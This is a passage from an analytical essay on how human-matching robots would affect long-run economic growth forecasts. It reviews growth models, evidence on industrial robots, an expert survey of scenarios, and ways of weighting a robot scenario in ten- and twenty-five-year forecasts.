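Even so, the bottleneck does not rule out fast growth in the near term. Doubling output in ten years requires growth of 7.2% a year, and a tenfold increase in desk work over the same period would produce about 6.2% a year. A forecaster can therefore predict very high growth for a decade without assuming any robots, provided that desk work becomes that abundant and firms can use it. The bottleneck matters most to forecasts of 20% or 30% annual growth over many years.

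### How robots raise the ceiling

A robot that matches human capabilities adds to the supply of physical work, so factories can increase both inputs in the formula. If each input grows tenfold, output grows tenfold. If robots could do every physical task and their numbers were unlimited, the ceiling on output would disappear.

Robots that can do only some physical tasks raise the limit on output but don't remove it. The figures below assume unlimited desk work, unlimited robots and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between all tasks. They also assume that the number of people doing the physical tasks robots cannot do stays the same.

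| Physical tasks robots can do | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| None | 2 times today's |
| 50% | 4 times |
| 81% | About 10 times |
| 90% | 20 times |
| All | No limit |

The 81% row is the minimum that meets the earlier definition of a human-matching robot, which is one that can do 90% of the tasks in 90% of physical occupations. A tenfold rise in output is far more than a forecast to 2036 has to cover, so the hardest fifth of physical tasks would not by itself hold back near-term growth, but the number of robots would.

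In the earlier production scenarios, robot production grows by 80% or 150% a year. Ten years after the first capable robot, the robot workforce equals 1% of the human one in the slower case and 18% in the faster one. If half of all human work is physical, those robots increase the supply of physical work by 2% and 36%. Output then rises by 1% and 15% if desk work is unchanged, or by 1.8% and 32% if desk work has already increased tenfold.

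Robots are worth roughly twice as much in an economy where AI has made desk work abundant, so a forecaster should not estimate the effects of robots and abundant desk work separately and add them. After five years, robots add less than 0.4% to output, even with the fastest production growth and abundant desk work.

### Three models of very fast growth

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing they need. Computers can do every task that needs less than a certain amount, and that amount rises exponentially. All tasks are necessary, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the economy behaves like the two-task example until machines can do the last task.

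In their "business-as-usual" scenario, firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and output grows by about 2% a year, much as it does now. A simple formula links the two in the long run:

growth = share of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, growth is twice the pace of automation, so automating 3% of the remaining tasks a year would support growth of 6%. But firms cannot keep up that pace by automating desk work alone. Suppose half of today's human tasks are physical and firms automate 4% of the remaining desk tasks every year. At first that is 2% of all the remaining tasks. After 20 years most of the remaining tasks are physical, and automating 4% of the desk tasks covers only 1.2% of all those that remain.

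In the scenario that Korinek and Suh call their baseline, machines can do everything within 20 years and growth settles at 18% a year, which would double output about every four years. In a faster scenario, full automation takes five years and the acceleration comes sooner. The 18% follows from a few assumed numbers:

growth = (output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ preference for steady spending

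= (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18

Once machines can do all the work, $100 of capital produces $50 of output a year. Of that, $10 replaces worn-out equipment. The other two numbers measure how willing people are to save now and consume later. If $100 of capital produced only $30, growth would be 8% instead of 18%. The result therefore depends on how productive a fully automated economy would be, which nobody has observed.

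The model is ambiguous about physical work. The paper's abstract defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks people can, but its introduction refers to all cognitive tasks, and the basic model also concentrates on these. Korinek and Suh cite Moravec's paradox to argue that computing also limits the automation of physical tasks, and they give walking over uneven ground as an example of a task that needs a lot of computing. But their 18% figure applies only if machines do everything that goes into output, including physical work such as plumbing, so it does not fit a forecast in which AGI handles only desk work.

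Another scenario in the same paper is closer to a world where software is highly capable but robots are still clumsy. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, perhaps cognitive ones, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first because too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. After about nine years, the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages rise while automation continues more slowly.

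Korinek and Suh also test what happens when production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which they give a weight of 10% in production. Growth then eventually stops, even though machines can do nearly all the work. Robots that match human capabilities would not remove this limit, although it could take decades to matter.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, starts from investment in computing. Spending on chips and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. The extra output pays for more computing, and the cycle repeats. In the model, the costs of expanding quickly and the tasks that remain scarce slow this cycle.

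According to Cunningham, *GATE*'s standard settings produce growth of 30% a year by 2035, a rate at which output doubles in under three years. The statements he quotes about growth before it reaches that rate are hard to reconcile. In one, growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and in another it is 12% when AI has automated 40%. The statements may refer to different settings.

*GATE* acknowledges that it does not separate manual tasks from cognitive ones. In effect, enough computing automates roofing just as it automates bookkeeping, and no one has to train a robot hand or build a million of them. The model also assumes a planner who invests to maximize people's long-run consumption. Cunningham lists the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion, far more than companies actually spent. He also quotes Ege Erdil, who helped create the model and wrote the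 essay on Moravec's paradox discussed earlier, as saying that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next decade. The model is better suited to comparing assumptions than to predicting a growth rate for 2035.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at the very long run and gives no dates. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. If AGI can do everything and computing keeps expanding, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work and output grows at the same rate as computing. If machines also do science, growth is faster still:

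output growth = growth in computing × (1 + 1/β)

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If computing grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year.

For physical work, Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job needs, and where it matters he treats "computing" as a bundle of computing and energy. Many of his examples of bottleneck work are physical, including feeding and housing people, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure. If each unit of that work also needs a robot body, output cannot grow faster in the long run than the supply of bodies, however quickly data centres expand. He lists hospitality as possibly supplementary, so a robot that cleans hotel rooms might save money without removing a bottleneck.

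A shortage of money to invest could also keep robot production from growing as fast as is technically possible. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) define "breakaway" as the point at which the income of machines' owners covers the whole cost of expanding automation. Until then, part of the investment has to come from workers' savings, and automation may reduce the wages that workers save from.

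### Models that keep physical work scarce

In their 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the classic argument for caution, which is that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Farming became vastly more productive over the past two centuries, but food is now a small part of what rich countries spend, so further improvements add little to their growth. Similarly, if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can keep growing at a steady, ordinary rate even as machines take over almost all tasks. Korinek and Suh built their business-as-usual scenario on this idea.

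The argument does not show that growth must stay ordinary, because it assumes that automation proceeds at a steady pace and never reaches the last task. A robot that could do nearly all physical work would break that assumption. The paper is therefore a good guide to a world where robots improve one job at a time, but a weaker one if a single machine can learn most jobs.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks require much more computing power than cognitive ones. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep doing it and labour keeps a constant share of income, whereas in Restrepo's version that share falls to zero.

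Growth in Bara's model remains high. If desk work and physical work have equal weights, computing grows by 22% a year and physical work doesn't grow, output grows by about 10% a year indefinitely. This is because he sets the elasticity of substitution between them to 1, so desk work can always make up for missing physical work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same economy could never more than double. The continued growth therefore results from his choice of elasticity, while his conclusion about wages follows from physical work being hard to automate.

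Bara illustrates the model with dates that need careful interpretation. He assumes that an hour of desk work takes 10¹⁴ computing operations and an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, or ten million times as many. The model economy has 10⁹ hours of human labour a year. Its computing capacity starts at 10²² operations a year and grows 22% annually. Bara correctly calculates that replacing all the desk work would take 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ operations a year, which the economy would reach after 11.5 years, and that replacing the physical work would take 10³⁰, which it would reach after 92.1 years.

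The example's starting figure for computing capacity appears to be wrong. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses the same number per year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the world could already do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year. On that basis, the world has enough computing for the desk work from the start, and for the physical work after about six years instead of 92.

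A billion hours a year is also very little labour, equal to the work of 500,000 full-time employees in a world with about 3.6 billion workers. The table changes one assumption at a time, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above.

| Assumption changed | Years until there is enough computing for the physical work |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Computing converted from per second to per year | 6 |
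| World workforce instead of 500,000 people | 50 |
| Computing doubles every year instead of growing by 22% | 14 |

The 92-year figure rests on a mistake in the units, so it is not evidence that robots are a century away. The six-year figure is no better as a forecast, because it compares all the world's computers with half a million workers. Computing is the only constraint on machines in the model, so none of these dates accounts for robot hands, training data or factories. The model is useful because it assigns separate costs to physical and cognitive work, which *GATE* does not.

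### What industrial robots have done so far

Industrial robots provide the best direct evidence of what robots do to an economy, although they can do far fewer tasks than the robots in these models. *Robots at Work*, a 2018 paper by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, estimates that greater use of robots across industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour worked. It finds no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined.

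Over ten years, 0.36 percentage points a year compounds to about 3.7%. Labour productivity includes the effect of extra equipment, so this figure should be compared with the task-accounting results after investment has adjusted, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The measured effect is within that range, which suggests that task accounting gives results of a sensible size.

The 0.36 points may be too high for early general-purpose robots. Firms put industrial robots where they worked best, mostly in factories with long runs of identical products, and rearranged production around them. Robots that fold hotel towels at a third of human speed are unlikely to save as much.

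In their 2020 paper *Robots and Jobs*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared local areas of the United States between 1990 and 2007 by how exposed their industries were to robots. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%. In his paper on AI, Acemoglu adds that most of the gains from robotics went to the owners and managers of firms.

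If production grew by 80% a year, 31 million capable robots would be at work worldwide after ten years, or about 8.6 for every thousand workers. If each had the effect of an industrial robot, the share of people in work would fall by about 1.7 percentage points and wages by 3.6%. These figures may be too large, because a slow humanoid probably displaces less work than an industrial robot. Lower employment would offset part of the growth that task accounting predicts.

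Evidence from earlier automation could understate the job losses that more capable robots would cause. A welder replaced by an industrial robot could still find work that the robot couldn't do, such as driving a van, stacking shelves or repairing roofs. A robot that matched human capabilities could do those jobs too. Output might then grow much faster than it did after earlier automation, while displaced workers might have fewer jobs to move into.

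## Deciding how much weight the robots get in a forecast

A forecaster who has estimated the robots' arrival date, number and effect on output still has to decide how much weight to give these estimates in the forecast. Most published forecasts leave out such estimates entirely, although readers often can't tell.

### What published forecasts assume about robots

In a 2023 report, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the ten years after firms widely adopted it. They explicitly assumed that AI could not automate jobs in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. On that basis, AI could automate 46% of the work in office and administrative jobs but only 6% in construction. Anyone who expects robots on building sites would have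 to add their effect separately.

Other estimates exclude robots because of the data they start from. Aghion and Bunel used ratings of the tasks that the language model GPT-4 could speed up. A task counts if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes, so replacing a roof doesn't qualify. Penn Wharton's projection also covers only generative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) notes that it runs to 2075, with a projected GDP gain of 3.7% by then. Leaving out robots is a much stronger assumption for 2075 than for 2035.

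The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, who made a related estimate, warn that sectors where AI makes little progress could hold back the whole economy. Many of those sectors probably depend on physical work, so capable robots would ease this constraint.

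Official growth forecasts give fewer clues, because a growth rate alone doesn't show what the forecaster assumed about robots. FRI compared nine forecasts of US growth for 2025 to 2029. The White House budget office forecast 2.8% a year. The other eight, including those from CBO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Federal Reserve, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. All eight are below the 2.4% average of the previous five years, so they leave no room for a large new supply of robot labour.

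CBO's longer-term projections also leave little room for a large productivity gain from robots. CBO expects total factor productivity to grow by an average of about 0.8% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 1.1% a year in the late 2040s. That increase of 0.3 percentage points would be very small if machines were doing most physical work by then.

### A survey that described the robots

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, is unusual because it told forecasters what the robots could do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and the economists who did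 were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and location, but this made little difference.

Each person considered three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The table shows each scenario's description of robots and the average probability that economists gave the scenario.

| Scenario | Robots in homes | Robots in advanced factories | Probability |
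|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Repeat precise tasks that need little adaptability | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Load a dishwasher in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without help | Switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, faster and more reliably than most people | Do the full range of tasks, including the most dexterous | 14.0% |

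The robots in the rapid scenario are close to human-matching robots, but faster and more reliable. However, the scenario doesn't mention care homes or building sites. Its cost test is also easier, because it compares a worker's salary only with the cost of computing, so a robot with a million-dollar body could pass. The robots don't have to be in use either, since the scenarios describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

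The chance of these robots existing is probably well below 14%, the probability respondents gave the rapid scenario as a whole. That scenario also includes AI that writes prize-winning novels, outperforms every freelance programmer and shortens years of research to months or days. Respondents judged which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match, so a world with this software but only clumsy robots could count as rapid. In their written explanations, those who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

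Opinions may also have changed since the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before Figure's test in 30 homes. FRI asked its regular panel about the same scenarios in February 2026, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. The panel has different members, so the later date may not explain the whole difference.

### Growth with and without the rapid scenario

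The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US growth. "Overall" means the forecast that takes all three scenarios into account. FRI combined the two groups of AI experts.

| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
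| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025 to 2029, economists expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median was close to 30%. The economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario, where their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%.

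FRI calculates that the extra percentage point or so of annual growth in the economists' rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. An ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars could cancel out some of the gains. Shortages of energy and chips could slow the spread of AI, and one economist wrote that "power plants and robots need to be built first". This need to build robots first is consistent with the earlier production estimates, in which robots were still a tiny share of the workforce after five years.

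The forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are of little use for judging the robots' effect, because that period ends almost a year before the late-2030 date the scenarios describe. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better guide, though the economists may have been too cautious in them. If production of a robot introduced at the end of 2030 grew by 80% a year, almost 600 million would be at work 15 years later. Growth of 3.5% would then look low, unless production slowed or the robots were much less useful than those in the scenario. FRI also suggests that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed charts of it prominently.

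### What the economists disagreed about

FRI measured where the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 came from:

- **Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario:** 78.7%
- **Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario:** 16.1%
- **Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen:** 4.9%
- **Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen:** 0.3%

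Disagreement about economic effects was therefore about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI's capabilities. Cunningham had concluded the opposite in his review of growth forecasts, writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

The two findings can be reconciled. The choice of scenario explains little of the spread in forecasts when people expect the rapid scenario to add only about a percentage point to growth. FRI illustrates its method with two imaginary forecasters who expect growth of 8% and 6% in the rapid scenario and about 2% otherwise, and for them the difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the spread. Cunningham's review included people who expect explosive growth, and FRI acknowledges that its sample may have missed the most extreme of them.

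Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could also be disagreement about robots. Two economists might both accept the rapid scenario, but one might imagine robots that can do plumbing and the other only excellent software. FRI thinks this effect was small, because people who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction.

A better estimate of when robots will arrive would therefore settle only part of the argument, because a forecaster also has to explain how quickly they would spread and what work they would do.

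### Three treatments at three horizons

A forecaster can build robots into the baseline, leave them out, or run them as a separate scenario with an assigned probability. The best choice depends on how far ahead the forecast extends.

Leaving human-matching robots out of a five-year forecast, to 2031, is easy to defend because they have only a 1.5% chance of being on sale by then, according to the earlier estimate. Less capable robots won't affect output much either. Raising US productivity by even 0.6% would take about twice as many robots as the highest shipment forecast implies for the whole world by 2030. The baseline should still include what companies spend on robot factories. A separate robot scenario is worth the effort mainly for someone exposed to one industry, such as a warehouse owner deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease.

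The estimates support leaving the robots out of the baseline for a ten-year forecast. The chance that a human-matching robot is on sale by 2036 is about 16%, but in nearly all of those cases factories will have had four years or less to build them. In the production estimates, robots added less than 0.4% to output after five years. Multiplying 16% by 0.4% gives an average effect of about 0.06% of output in 2036. If makers started with ten times as many robots, the effect would be about 0.6%, still small beside the 23% growth that CBO expects by then.

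In a near-term forecast, general-purpose robots fit best in a separate scenario, which can show what their early arrival would do to jobs and investment without changing the central forecast. There is also a reasonable case for adding them to the central forecast gradually, because a forecaster who waits until robots are certain may have to make one large revision, which would disrupt any budget that relied on the old forecast. CBO's small adjustment for generative AI avoids this problem, but CBO could point to firms that were already using the software. There is no comparable evidence yet for general-purpose robots.

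In a **twenty-five-year** forecast, the chance that the robots arrive by 2051 is about 58%, so leaving them out means assuming something less likely than not. Building them in means choosing one path from a very wide range, while a weighted scenario keeps the range visible. The example below uses the output gains calculated earlier for an economy with ten times as much desk work. It assumes that factories have been building the robots for ten years, and it splits the 58% between two rates of production growth as a matter of judgement.

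| Position in 2051 | Probability | Extra output |
|---|---|---|
| No human-matching robot on sale | 42% | 0% |
| On sale, production growing 80% a year | 43% | 1.8% |
| On sale, production growing 150% a year | 15% | 32% |

The average gain is 5.6%, or about 0.2 percentage points a year over 25 years. The median gain is 1.8%, because the first row has less than half the probability and the first two rows together have more than half. Almost all of the average comes from the 15% case, so a forecaster who publishes 5.6% should explain that it is not the most likely result.

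### How a scenario changes the average

The average, or mean, growth rate comes from a simple sum:

mean growth = growth without the scenario + probability of the scenario × extra growth in it

If ordinary growth is 2.1% a year, a 14% chance of adding 0.8 percentage points raises the mean by 0.14 × 0.8, or about 0.11 points. A 5% chance of 30% growth raises it by 0.05 × 27.9, or about 1.4 points.

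| | Mean growth | Median growth |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 14% chance of 0.8 points more | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 5% chance of 30% growth | 3.5% | 2.2% |

The median hardly changes in the last row because only 5% of outcomes are extreme. Including them moves the median to the 52.6th percentile of the ordinary outcomes. If ordinary growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the spread in the economists' forecasts, the median rises by only 0.1 points. The rise would be the same if the scenario had 300% growth.

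The 0.8 points in the first example is the difference between the economists' forecast of 3.3% for the rapid scenario and their overall forecast of 2.5%. Adding the 0.11 points to that 2.5% would count the rapid scenario twice, because the overall forecast already includes it. The 0.11 points should be added only to a forecast that left the scenario out.

Averaging growth rates also understates average output, because fast growth compounds. Ten years at 2.1% makes the economy 23% larger, while ten years at 30% makes it almost 14 times its original size. With a 5% chance of the faster path, average output after ten years is 86% higher than today, but growth at the mean rate of 3.5% would make it only 41% higher. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the user wants average growth or average output.

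### Mean, median or tail

A budget office that publishes one central path usually needs the median, which is as likely to be too low as too high. If a treasury planned its spending around the average in the last example, it would prepare for an economy 86% larger. In 95% of cases the economy would be only 23% larger, and if the treasury collects a fixed share of output, its revenue would be about a third lower than planned.

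The mean is more useful to an investor who holds small stakes in many robot companies, because one enormous success can pay for all the failures. It also suits a government that is deciding how much to spend on research and can afford to lose the money.

Other users need to know about unlikely outcomes as well as the median. An agency that pays benefits has to be able to cope with a bad decade, even if one is unlikely. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now. But when FRI pooled the economists' full ranges, it found about a 14% chance that the share would be below 45%.

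Users can't get a mean from a survey by averaging its medians. Suppose three people expect growth of 3%, 4% and 20% in a robot scenario. The median is 4% and the mean is 9%. If the scenario has a 14% probability and ordinary growth is 2%, it adds 0.3 percentage points to the forecast using the median and 1 point using the mean. The person who expects 20% growth may also think the scenario is more likely than the others do. A forecaster should therefore combine each person's probability and growth rate before averaging across people.

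Published results rarely allow this. FRI's main figures are medians of people's middle estimates, and its pooled ranges cap growth at 10%, so both leave out much of what an explosive scenario would add to a mean. One person's answers can also contradict each other. In 38% of the public's growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029, and 7% of the economists', the overall range was too narrow for the probability the person had given to the rapid scenario. FRI dropped these answers from its analysis of disagreement.

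### Too many steps, or none

Several things have to go right before a human-matching robot can go on sale, and forecasters often combine the probabilities of these steps badly, for example by multiplying them as if the steps were independent. In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. That one result can't prove the forecast was wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones.

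The same applies to robots. The table compares two ways of judging the steps to a sale by 2036, using illustrative probabilities.

| Step | Judged separately | If the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software can handle most physical tasks | 40% | 40% |
| Hands and sensors are good enough | 40% | 60% |
| The robot lasts long enough | 50% | 80% |
| Regulators approve it | 60% | 90% |
| It costs no more than a worker | 50% | 85% |
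| All five | 2% | 15% |

The probabilities in the last column are higher because success at one step helps with the next. For example, software that could handle most physical tasks would attract a lot of investment in better robot hands. Some steps can also be avoided, as when robots use wheels to reduce the danger of falling. A forecaster can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into ever smaller steps and multiplying their probabilities.

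The opposite error is to ignore the steps. Someone impressed by a robot's software might take the 40% from the first row and apply it to the whole robot, or even to its effect on growth. But 40% is almost three times the 15% chance of a sale, and using it ignores the time factories need to build the robots.

Conditional probabilities help with both errors, but a forecaster can still adjust them until they give the desired answer. It therefore helps to compare the result with an estimate that uses no steps, such as the figure of about 14% for the next ten years from Laplace's rule. If the two estimates had differed by a factor of ten, the forecaster would need to find out why before publishing either.

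### Signs that should change the weight

A forecaster should decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. Otherwise any new robot video can seem to justify a revision. The thresholds below are judgements, and most use the end of 2028 because that leaves time to revise a forecast for 2036.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Raise the weight if | Lower the weight if |
|---|---|---|---|
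| Chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% success at three practised tasks, in the maker's own test | 90% at ten unpractised tasks, in an independent test | Still below 70% at the three practised tasks at the end of 2028 |
| Work the cameras can't see | Not part of Figure's test | 90% at jobs such as tightening a hidden bolt | No robot above 50% at the end of 2028 |
| Human help | Few makers disclose it | Under 3 minutes an hour across 1,000 robots | Over 12 minutes an hour at the end of 2028 |
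| Life of a jointed hand | Too short for most industrial use, according to Brooks | 5,000 hours of factory work | Under 1,000 hours at the end of 2028 |
| Humanoids going to factories and warehouses | 18% of shipments | Over 50%, with repeat orders | Under 25% in 2028 |
| Humanoid shipments | 38,000 in nine months | Over 300,000 in 2028 | Under 100,000 in 2028 |
| Cost of an hour's human work | $24 in the worked example | Under $12 in customers' accounts | Over $24 in customers' accounts in 2028 |

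The first four signs mainly affect the estimated arrival date. If robots passed all four upper thresholds by the end of 2028, a forecaster could move 20 percentage points of probability from the slowest case for remaining research to the fastest. In the earlier model, that would raise the chance of a human-matching robot by 2036 from 16% to 36%. If robots were below all four lower thresholds, the fastest case would be hard to defend. Moving its 10 points to the slowest case would cut the chance to 6%.

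The last three affect how quickly robots would spread. Shipments of 300,000 robots in 2028 would mean growth of roughly 140% a year from 2026, close to the fastest production scenario. But shipments should raise the weight only if the robots are doing useful work. Announcements and large investments should count for very little, because neither is evidence that a robot can do a full day's work.

One of FRI's survey questions is a stricter test. It asks about a single household robot, on sale to the public, that can do at least four of five chores as well as the median person and succeed more than 99% of the time. The chores are filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. Such a robot couldn't do most care or construction work. But if one went on sale by 2030, a forecaster would need a very good reason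 to leave general-purpose robots out of the next ten-year baseline.
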